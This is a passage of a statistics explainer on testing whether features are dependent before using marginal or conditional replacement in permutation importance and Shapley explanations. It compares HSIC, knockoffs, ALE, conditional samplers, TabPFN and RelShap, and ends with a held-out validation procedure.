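An analyst can also use the classifier to find which features depend on each other, by listing the spliced rows it recognizes with the most confidence and looking for combinations such as retired children. The classifier's permutation importance is less useful for this, because calculating it would require more spliced rows.

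### Which check finds which example

| Check | X₂ = X₁² | X₃ = X₁X₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson or rank correlation between pairs | No | No | No |
| Distance correlation, HSIC or mutual information between pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same three measures, each feature against all the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression on real and spliced rows, with squares and products of pairs | No | No | No |
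| Flexible classifier on real and spliced rows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" assumes enough rows and sensible settings. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's, replace values with their ranks and detect any relationship that keeps rising or keeps falling, but none of the three examples has such a relationship.

Molnar and colleagues recommend using at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence. In their example, two features have a near-zero correlation but an obvious pattern in their scatter plot. Pearson's test does not detect the dependence, while the HSIC test rejects independence. Running HSIC on pairs of features would follow their advice but still miss an XOR relationship among three features. For explanations that replace features, testing each feature against all the others jointly matters as much as using a non-linear measure.

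### Dependence on the label is a different question

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, instead use these measures to find which features the label depends on, without fitting a model. They let v(S) be the distance correlation or HSIC between the label and the features in S, then use Shapley values to divide the total among the features.

In their first example, five independent features are uniform between −1 and 1, and the label is

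2X₂² + 4X₃² + 6X₄² + 8X₅²

They generated 10,000 rows and fitted straight lines to samples of 1,000. The line for X₄ had an R² of 0.0043, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.013, so it explained less than half a percent of the label's variation. The right curve in X₄ would explain 30%. Shapley values based on R² also failed to detect the dependence, because they only divide up R².

Their second example is XOR, with X₃ as the label. Every measure was zero between the label and either feature alone. The distance correlation between the label and both features together was 0.53, and the Shapley value gave each feature half of that. (Their formula uses the squared distance correlation, which would be 0.28, but 0.53 is the unsquared value.) They also trained XGBoost, a tree method, which classified perfectly, but its built-in score assigned almost all the importance to one feature.

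In both examples, marginal replacement would be safe for a model that predicts the label from these features. The features are independent of one another, so combining their values from different data points creates no unusual inputs, however strongly the label depends on them. High values of these measures between the features and the label are therefore no reason to avoid marginal replacement.

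To check which features can be replaced, the method leaves out the label and tests each feature against the others. For each feature j, it computes the distance correlation or HSIC between column j and all the other features. A permutation test then shows whether the result could be due to chance. In the XOR example, X₃ has a distance correlation of 0.53 with X₁ and X₂ together, so splicing it is unsafe if another model uses it as an input.

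The Shapley values can then help identify which features depend on one another and may need to be replaced as a group. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 subsets of the other 19 for every feature tested. Fryer and colleagues also warn that these measures can fall when a set grows, so a feature involved in a dependence might get a low Shapley value. The analyst should therefore test the total rather than the individual values.

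### Irrelevant features, categories and many tests

Comparing a feature with all the others can make dependence harder to detect, because most of the others may be irrelevant to that feature. Suppose 18 unrelated coin flips join X₁ and X₂ in the XOR example. Distances between rows then mostly reflect the unrelated flips. If the analyst sets γ² to the average squared distance between rows, it takes about 130 rows, rather than about 5, for the true HSIC to match one standard deviation of chance variation. With hundreds of irrelevant features, a test on a data set of ordinary size could easily miss the pattern. Classifiers that select features may cope better, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab leave open the question of how much power is achievable in high dimensions.

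Analysts often turn a categorical feature such as region into several columns of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row. These columns depend on each other by construction, so the analyst should shuffle them together, as one feature. Shuffling them separately would create rows with two regions or none. To use distance correlation on categories, the analyst must define a distance between them, for example 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) extends the measure to other kinds of distance, but a zero still proves independence only under certain conditions. The nearest-neighbor formula for mutual information fails when many rows have identical values, because the distance to the nearest neighbor is then zero. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts the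 nearest-neighbor approach to such data.

Molnar and colleagues list simpler measures of dependence between categorical features, including Goodman and Kruskal's lambda. Lambda measures how much knowing one feature improves the best guess of another, and it can be zero even when the features are dependent. For example, if most people in every region rent their homes, the best guess is "renter" whatever the region, so lambda is zero even if the share of renters varies from 55% to 95%.

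Testing many features also produces false alarms. Molnar and colleagues calculate that 50 independent tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when no dependence exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Holm's version does the same for the smallest p-value, then divides by one less for each next smallest, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls false alarms equally well and misses fewer real dependencies. Both corrections require enough shuffles to reach the lower thresholds, since the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(1 + B). With 20 features and an overall level of 5%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0025, which takes at least 399 shuffles.

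### Small dependencies and missed ones

In a large data set, a test will reject independence even when the dependence is too weak to matter much. Székely and colleagues prove that if there is any dependence, their test statistic grows without limit as the number of rows increases. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.01, the correlation estimated from a million rows will be about ten standard errors from zero, so the test will almost certainly reject independence. But the mutual information is only 0.00005 nats, and splicing can change a model's average output by at most 0.5% of its range. The analyst should therefore look at the size of the dependence as well as the p-value.

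A failure to reject independence is just as easy to misread, because it can mean that the features are independent, that there are too few rows, as in the six-row example, or that the measure is poor at detecting the kind of dependence present. More data helps, but no finite sample can rule out every form of dependence. For example, if y = cos(δx), a large enough δ makes the oscillations too fine to detect with the available rows.

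An analyst can test what a check would have detected by planting a known dependence in the data. They first shuffle a column to make it independent of the others, then replace some of the shuffled values, for example in 10% of the rows, with values that depend on two other features. They run the whole check on the altered data and repeat the process, say, 100 times. If the check detects the planted dependence 95 times, it would probably have detected a real one of the same form and strength. Planting a curve and an XOR-like pattern as well as a straight line shows more of what the check can miss.

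### A procedure for checking a data set

1. List the features that the model takes as inputs. Leave out the label, and treat the columns for one category as a single feature.
2. Write down any rules that connect the features, such as a lender's limit on debt or the fact that diastolic blood pressure is below systolic. If a rule excludes combinations that splicing would create, marginal replacement does not preserve the distribution, and no test is needed to show it.
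3. Look at scatter plots and correlations. A strong correlation also settles the question, but an absence of correlation doesn't.
4. Decide in advance how much dependence is acceptable. A limit of 0.02 nats keeps the shift in the average output below 10% of its range, and 0.005 nats keeps it below 5%.
5. For permutation importance, test each feature of interest against all the others. Use distance correlation or HSIC with at least several hundred shuffles, and apply Holm's correction if there is more than one feature.
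6. For Shapley values, begin with a single classifier test in which every column of the spliced rows has been shuffled separately. The divergence between these rows and the real ones is at least as large as the mutual information between any two groups of features, so a small divergence covers every set in the calculation. If the classifier can tell the rows apart, test each feature against the rest to find the source.
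7. Estimate the size of any dependence with the classifier's lower bound on mutual information, and read the spliced rows that the classifier recognizes most easily. A lower bound above the limit from step 4 shows that marginal replacement could distort explanations, though whether it does depends on the model. A lower bound below the limit doesn't show that it is safe.
8. If the tests find nothing, plant dependencies just large enough to matter and repeat the checks. Use marginal replacement if the checks find the planted dependencies reliably, and report which kinds and sizes they could detect. If the checks miss them, collect more rows or treat the features as dependent.

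## Whether distribution-preserving replacements can be estimated well enough

Counting rows was enough to make conditional draws from the applicants' table because its four rows were the whole population. In a real data set with continuous features, usually no two rows share the same known values, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. An exact Shapley calculation needs an estimate for every set of known features except the empty set and the full one, which makes 16,382 sets for 14 features.

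### How accurate an estimate has to be

The bound for marginal draws also covers estimated draws. Suppose a sampler draws the unknown features u from Q(u | s) when the true distribution is P(u | s). Let D be the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the known values s. If the output lies between a and b, then

average absolute error in v(S) ≤ (b − a) √(D/2)

A marginal draw is a sampler that ignores s, and its D is the mutual information. An estimated sampler has a better guarantee than a marginal draw whenever its D is smaller than this.

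For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, the mutual information is 0.83 nats. If an analyst assumes normal distributions but estimates the correlation as 0.85, D is only about 0.04 nats, and the bound falls from 64% of the output's range to 13%. So a rough estimate can be much better than none. But in this example the analyst assumes the right kind of distribution, and with real data the analyst doesn't know which kind is right.

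### Gaussian, copula and nearest-row samplers

Aas and colleagues proposed three samplers. The Gaussian sampler treats all the features as jointly normal. Let μ be the vector of averages and Σ the covariance matrix, with S for the known features and U for the unknown ones. The unknown features then follow a normal distribution with

mean = μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_UU − Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SU

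For the thermometers, this gives a mean of 0.9x₂ and a variance of 0.19, as before. The analyst estimates μ and Σ once and can use them for every set S.

The Gaussian copula sampler converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes about 1. It then applies the same formulas on that scale and converts the draws back. The method handles skewed features, but it still assumes that the features are jointly normal on the new scale.

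The nearest-row sampler takes the unknown values from training rows with similar known values, so it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. But the analyst has to decide how similar the known values must be. If applicant C's income of 60 is known and the sampler accepts incomes within 20 of it, it uses the debts of B, C and D. One draw in three then gives C a debt of 10, which no one in the table with an income of 60 has. When many features are known, even the nearest rows are far away.

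### Learning v(S) without drawing any rows

Conditional Shapley values require only the average prediction given the known features, x_S. This average is also the guess with the smallest mean squared error, so the analyst can estimate it by training a regression model to predict f(x) from x_S. The training uses f's outputs only on real rows, not altered ones.

Frye and colleagues compared this direct approach with a generative one. For the direct approach, they trained one network to predict f(x) from any set of known features, with a special code in place of the unknown ones. For the generative approach, they used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few hidden numbers, from which a decoder reconstructs the row. They trained another network to predict the hidden numbers from the known features alone, and the decoder turns those predictions into values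 for the unknown features.

They scored both by the average squared gap between f(x) and the estimated v(S) on test data:

| Data | Marginal draw | Generative model | Direct regression | Counting matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

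A perfect estimate would not score zero, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. The expected score has two parts:

average of [f(X) − estimate]² = average of [f(X) − v(S)]² + average of [v(S) − estimate]²

The drug data, with ten yes-or-no features, was the only dataset for which the researchers could estimate the unavoidable part of the error by counting. Subtracting that part leaves a squared error of 0.0198 for marginal draws, 0.0100 for the generative model and 0.0005 for direct regression. Taking square roots gives typical errors in v(S) of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02, on outputs that are probabilities. Compared with marginal draws, the generative model removed only about half of the squared error, while direct regression removed nearly all of it.

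Direct regression was also more stable. Over ten training runs on the drug data, its score had a standard deviation of 0.0002, compared with 0.0007 for the generative model, and it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. However, the analyst has to train a new regression for each model it explains, whereas one generative model works for any model that uses the same data. Direct regression also can't produce the altered rows that permutation importance needs.

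### Tabular foundation models

Training a separate regression for each set of features is usually more accurate than training one for all sets, but it takes far longer. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests a way to avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes training rows, their outcomes and new rows as a single input, and predicts the outcomes for the new rows without further training. The analyst gives it only the columns in S, with f(x) as the outcome.

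The table uses the same kind of score as before, so lower is better. The scales differ between data sets.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Census income, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draw | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
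| Random forest for each set | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN for each set | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

In the abalone data, where the measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, every conditional method in the table reduces the score by more than 80%, so which of these methods is used matters much less than whether one is used at all.

TabPFN took about two minutes on these abalone data, while the autoencoder took two and a half hours. On the census data, TabPFN took three days and a tree-based method took 35. These times aren't directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

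On the wine data, TabPFN hardly improved on marginal draws. The paper describes it as slightly worse than tree-based methods there, but its score is twice that of the random forests, and even its best version scored 0.129. The model being explained was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and TabPFN does better with smooth functions. An earlier comparison recommended estimating v(S) with a model similar to the one being explained.

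The paper also includes a simulation with eight normal features, where the true Shapley values are known. The Gaussian and related methods did best, as expected when their assumption holds. They did notably worse when the features followed a Burr distribution instead.

### The six-hour calculation for a linear model

For a linear model, computing v(S) requires only the average values of the unknown features, so the analyst doesn't need to sample rows. Chen and colleagues compute these averages with the Gaussian formula. In the two-feature formula given earlier, the dependence between the features enters only through r/2, which is the same for every row. With more features, matrices replace r/2. Computing these matrices exactly takes about d³ × 2ᵈ steps for d features, but the analyst does this once and can then explain any row with a few matrix multiplications.

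With 1,000 genes, there are too many feature subsets (2ᵈ) to evaluate them all, so Chen and colleagues approximated the matrices from 1,000 samples. The calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. It also required a covariance matrix with 499,500 different correlations, and in their simulations the estimates converged more slowly when features were more highly correlated.

### When one feature is an exact function of another

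The Gaussian formula can fail when features are exactly related. For example, if two known features are copies of each other, Σ_SS has no inverse. *RelShap*, a method from August 2026, uses such relations directly. It looks for functional dependencies, where one or more features determine the value of another. It finds them in the database's rules, the query that built the table and the data.

In the paper's example, a lender's table contains each applicant's age and a "life stage" of young, middle or older, which follows from age. To explain why a 35-year-old was rejected, ordinary KernelSHAP keeps the age and may take the life stage from a 63-year-old, which produces an "older" person of 35. It ranks life stage first, with a credit of 0.23. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever the age is 35. Life stage then gets no credit and age ranks first, although a feature implied by another won't always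 get zero credit.

RelShap also saves time. Once age is known, adding life stage changes nothing, so the program evaluates {age} and {age, life stage} only once.

If RelShap applies the rule that links income to debt in the applicants' table, A gets −15 for income and −5 for debt, the same as with conditional draws. But the method ignores dependence that isn't an exact rule. In its basic form it still gives the 35-year-old the employment status of the 63-year-old, so its rows satisfy the exact rules but don't follow the joint distribution. No exact rule links the readings of two noisy thermometers, so RelShap would use ordinary marginal draws for them.

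Small tables can also contain accidental rules. Each of the four applicants has a different age, so age appears to determine income and debt. *RelShap* sensibly has users inspect the rules before applying them.

### Shuffling residuals on a normal scale

Borgonovo and colleagues designed an algorithm for permutation importance that changes one feature at a time:

1. Convert every feature to a normal scale by rank, as in the copula sampler.
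2. Predict feature j from all the others by regression on that scale, using a method that can fit curves.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to get the residuals, and shuffle the residuals among the rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to its new row's prediction.
5. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank.

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 on the normal scale, and a row has z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 1. The regression predicts 0.9 for z₁, which leaves a residual of 0.3. If shuffling replaces that residual with −0.5, the new value of z₁ is 0.4, and the row's first feature moves from the 88th percentile to the 66th.

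The proof that the new rows have the right distribution assumes a Gaussian copula, which makes the residuals independent of the other features, so a residual from one row is just as plausible in any other row.

A curved relationship can break this assumption. Let X₁ be standard normal and X₂ = X₁². Someone who knows that X₂ is 4 knows that X₁ is 2 or −2, with equal probability, so the regression predicts 0 for X₁. It predicts 0 for every other row too. The residuals are then the original values, and the algorithm does the same as an ordinary shuffle. Almost every new row is impossible. (Replacing X₂ works, because X₁ predicts it exactly and there is nothing left to shuffle.)

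The assumption can also fail when the estimated average is right but the spread of the residuals isn't constant. Under a Clayton copula, two features stay close together at low values and differ more at high ones. Shuffling the residuals would move large ones from rows with high values to rows with low values, where such gaps rarely occur.

In the ten-feature simulation, the algorithm brought the scores of the correlated pair close to the true conditional value of 0.033 for the linear regression and the neural network. The random forest's scores varied more. But the simulation generated its features from a Gaussian copula, so it couldn't show how well the algorithm works when that assumption fails.

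### Knockoffs

Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to choose features while limiting the expected share of false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without using the outcome. The analyst typically gives a model both the real features and the knockoffs. A feature that adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide should appear no more important than its knockoff, on average.

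For this comparison to be fair, the knockoffs must satisfy an exchangeability condition. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. This is stricter than the condition for a conditional draw, where one new value only has to fit the real values of the other features.

In the thermometer example, suppose an analyst draws a new X₁ given the real X₂, and separately a new X₂ given the real X₁. Each new value has a correlation of 0.9 with the other thermometer's real reading, so each draw on its own preserves the distribution. But the two new values have a correlation of only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 with each other, not the 0.9 that knockoffs require. To produce valid knockoffs, the analyst has to create all the copies jointly.

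Exact duplicates of all the features satisfy exchangeability, but replacing a feature with its duplicate would change no prediction, so every feature would look unimportant. Useful knockoffs should therefore differ from the originals as much as exchangeability allows.

Borgonovo and colleagues also construct knockoffs on the normal scale and prove that these are valid under a Gaussian copula. Residual shuffling and knockoffs should then give similar scores if the theory's other conditions hold. On the Boston housing data, however, the conflicting scores mentioned earlier for the zoning feature were 0.72 from residual shuffling and 54 from knockoffs, and a disagreement this large is a reason to trust neither. Most rows have a value of zero for that feature, and converting values by rank cannot turn so many ties into a normal distribution.

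### Fitting a new model without the feature

The analyst can avoid altered rows by training a new model without the feature and measuring how much the error rises. Variants keep the column but fill it with shuffled values or conditional draws before retraining. Each model makes predictions only for real rows.

Hooker and Mentch prove a theorem that links retraining to conditional importance. It applies to least-squares regression with squared error, when the dependence between the features is also linear. In large samples, all of these scores are proportional to

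βⱼ² × the variance of xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained

where βⱼ is the coefficient. Removing the feature gives this amount per row, and a conditional draw gives twice as much. In their simulations the methods also ranked the features similarly for random forests and neural networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

All of these measures give correlated features less credit. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise and the two thermometers have a correlation of 0.9, removing either one raises the squared error by 0.19. Removing both raises it by 3.8, ten times the sum of the separate scores. If the thermometers were perfect copies, each score would be zero. Dividing a feature's score by the variance in that feature that the other features leave unexplained recovers the squared coefficient, but Hooker and Mentch note that this is exact only for linear models. They recommend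 removing correlated features together and retraining. A conditional Shapley value based on squared error would split the 3.8 equally, giving each thermometer 1.9.

Retraining also explains a different model from the one in use, so it can't tell an applicant how the lender's existing model treated them.

### Accumulated local effects

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in 2020 as an alternative to partial dependence. An ALE plot moves each row only a short distance:

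1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each row in an interval, set the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, with the row's other values unchanged, and subtract the predictions.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right to get the height of the curve.

For the four applicants, the average prediction at incomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80 is 10, 30, 30 and 50. The average doesn't rise between 40 and 60 because debt rises too. An ALE plot with steps of 20 holds each person's debt fixed, so it rises by 20 at every step, as the formula does. The plot for age is flat because the model ignores age. ALE therefore assigns no effect to an unused feature, as marginal replacement does, but it keeps the altered rows closer to the data than marginal replacement does.

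Using intervals does not always keep the replacements close enough to the data. The middle step moves applicant B to an income of 60 with a debt of 10, a combination that does not appear in the table. Intervals must be narrow compared with how much the feature varies once the other features are known. For two thermometers that agree to within about 0.01 degrees, this could require hundreds of intervals with very few rows in each.

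Borgonovo and colleagues tried to turn ALE plots into importance scores. One score averages half the squared change across each interval. For a coefficient of 1 on a feature between 0 and 1, this is 0.005 with ten intervals and 0.00005 with a hundred, so the score depends mostly on the number of intervals. They also tested a score based on slopes, which gave the correlated pair in the ten-feature simulation the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅. These scores match the coefficients but don't measure what each feature adds to the others.

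### Using only real rows, or changing the inputs

Mase and colleagues avoid altered rows by averaging over real people who resemble the person being explained. To find v(income) for applicant A, they would average the predictions for everyone whose income is similar. If "similar" means within 20, this group is A and B, with an average of 20. Everyone's debt is within 20 of A's, so the group for debt is the whole table, with an average of 30. Only A and B are similar to A in both features, so income gets −10 and debt gets 0. Added to the overall average of 30, these credits give 20, but the model's prediction for A is 10. A stricter definition of similarity would fix this here, but in a table with many features it can leave A alone in the group even when only one feature is known.

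Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors, which would make marginal and conditional draws the same. For example, if two thermometer readings x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with equal variance, their average m and their difference d = x₁ − x₂ are independent. The model x₁ + 2x₂ becomes 3m − d/2. When both thermometers read 1, m gets a credit of 3 and d gets 0.

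But the analyst can rewrite the same model in other ways. The part of x₂ that x₁ doesn't predict, e = x₂ − 0.9x₁, is independent of x₁, and the model also equals 2.8x₁ + 2e. Now x₁ gets a credit of 2.8 and e gets 0.2. The analyst must now choose the factors instead of a draw, and a rejected applicant may find credits for such factors hard to use.

### Confidence intervals

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, published in September 2026, neither shapr nor xplainfi provides intervals with established coverage for conditional Shapley importance. The paper proposes such an interval for a feature's importance over a whole data set, measured by how much knowing the feature reduces the squared gap between f(x) and v(S).

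Simply averaging B conditional draws to estimate v(S) makes the squared gap too large, because random error in the average adds the variance of the predictions divided by B. The method therefore splits the draws into two halves, computes a separate average from each and multiplies the two gaps:

(f(x) − average of one half) × (f(x) − average of the other half)

The errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average. The method also fits its Gaussian copula on rows it does not score.

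A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The simulation used the model 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with 500 rows and 60 repetitions for each correlation between x₁ and x₂:

| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

With only 60 repetitions, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but the decline at high correlations is clear. The intervals become too narrow when the features are nearly redundant, which is also when the choice between conditional and marginal draws matters most. The paper reports that more data does not correct the intervals. It recommends grouping features whose correlation is about 0.9 or higher, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

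Assuming the wrong copula causes a different error. When the true dependence followed a Clayton copula instead of the assumed Gaussian one, coverage fell to 0.80 and 0.88 for the two dependent features. The interval then centers on the value that the Gaussian copula implies, so more data would narrow the interval without correcting its center.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

Marginal draws don't require estimating a conditional distribution, but their results can still be unstable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained models and inputs with different random sets of 100 background rows. They tested five types of model on four data sets covering income, credit and diabetes. In one case, two runs for the same rejected loan applicant had no top-three features in common, even though the model was confident in its prediction.

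The disagreement was widespread. Measures based on the size of the credits often made explanations look stable when the features' ranking had changed, sometimes including the top feature. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on small data sets and less on large ones.

Some of this noise is easy to predict. If the predictions for a given v(S) have a standard deviation of σ, an average over 100 random rows has a standard error of σ/10, which is enough to reorder features with similar credits. Using more background rows reduces the error but takes longer. A single run of one setup with 9,000 test cases already took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

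Explanations can be stable across runs and still be wrong. Replacing the random rows with cluster averages reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Similarly, a conditional sampler with the wrong copula could lead to nearly the same wrong explanation every time.

### Why no sampler works for every distribution

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that conditional independence can't be tested without assumptions when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

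Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z. We can round Z to ten decimal places and encode the value of X in the digits after that. This barely changes Z, but Z now determines X, so Y adds no information about X once Z is known, and X and Y are independent given Z. No test can distinguish the altered data from the original using a realistic sample, so a test that detects the original dependence would also give a false positive on the altered data. Tests of ordinary, unconditional independence don't have this problem, because shuffling the values of one variable shows what independent data would look like.

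This limits conditional samplers too. An analyst who knew the exact distribution of X given Z could draw many new versions of X and check whether the real X is more closely related to Y than the drawn versions are, which would be a valid test of conditional independence. A sampler that was accurate for every distribution would therefore allow a test that Shah and Peters proved impossible.

In practice, analysts assume that small changes in the known features cause only small changes in the distribution of the others. This is often reasonable for income or blood pressure, but less so for account numbers or postal codes, where changing a single digit can change that distribution a lot.

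### Comparing sampled rows with held-out rows

An analyst can still look for errors in a particular sampler:

1. Fit the sampler on one part of the data and set the rest aside.
2. Divide the held-out rows into two halves. In one half, hide some features and let the sampler fill them in from the others. Leave the other half unchanged.
3. Train a classifier to tell sampled rows from real ones, as in the test for spliced rows, and measure its accuracy on rows it hasn't seen.
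4. Repeat this with different sets of hidden features, including small and large ones.
5. Run the same test on marginal draws for comparison.

The held-out rows matter because a nearest-row sampler copies values from its training data, so comparing its output with those same rows could overstate its quality. The sampler also must not have access to the values it is replacing, or it could pass the comparison by returning every row unchanged.

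High accuracy shows that the two kinds of row differ, but low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak. If the classifier recognizes the sampled rows as easily as the marginal ones, the extra work has probably helped little.

The squared-error score for v(S) is also useful, but it can't replace this test. Suppose a sampler always fills in exactly 0.9x₂ for the first thermometer. For a linear model, every v(S) is exactly right, but the two readings in the sampler's rows almost always agree closely. An alarm that sounds when the readings differ by more than 1 would almost never go off on these rows, though it goes off on 2.5% of real ones. An analyst who plans to use one sampler for several models should check the rows as well as the predictions.
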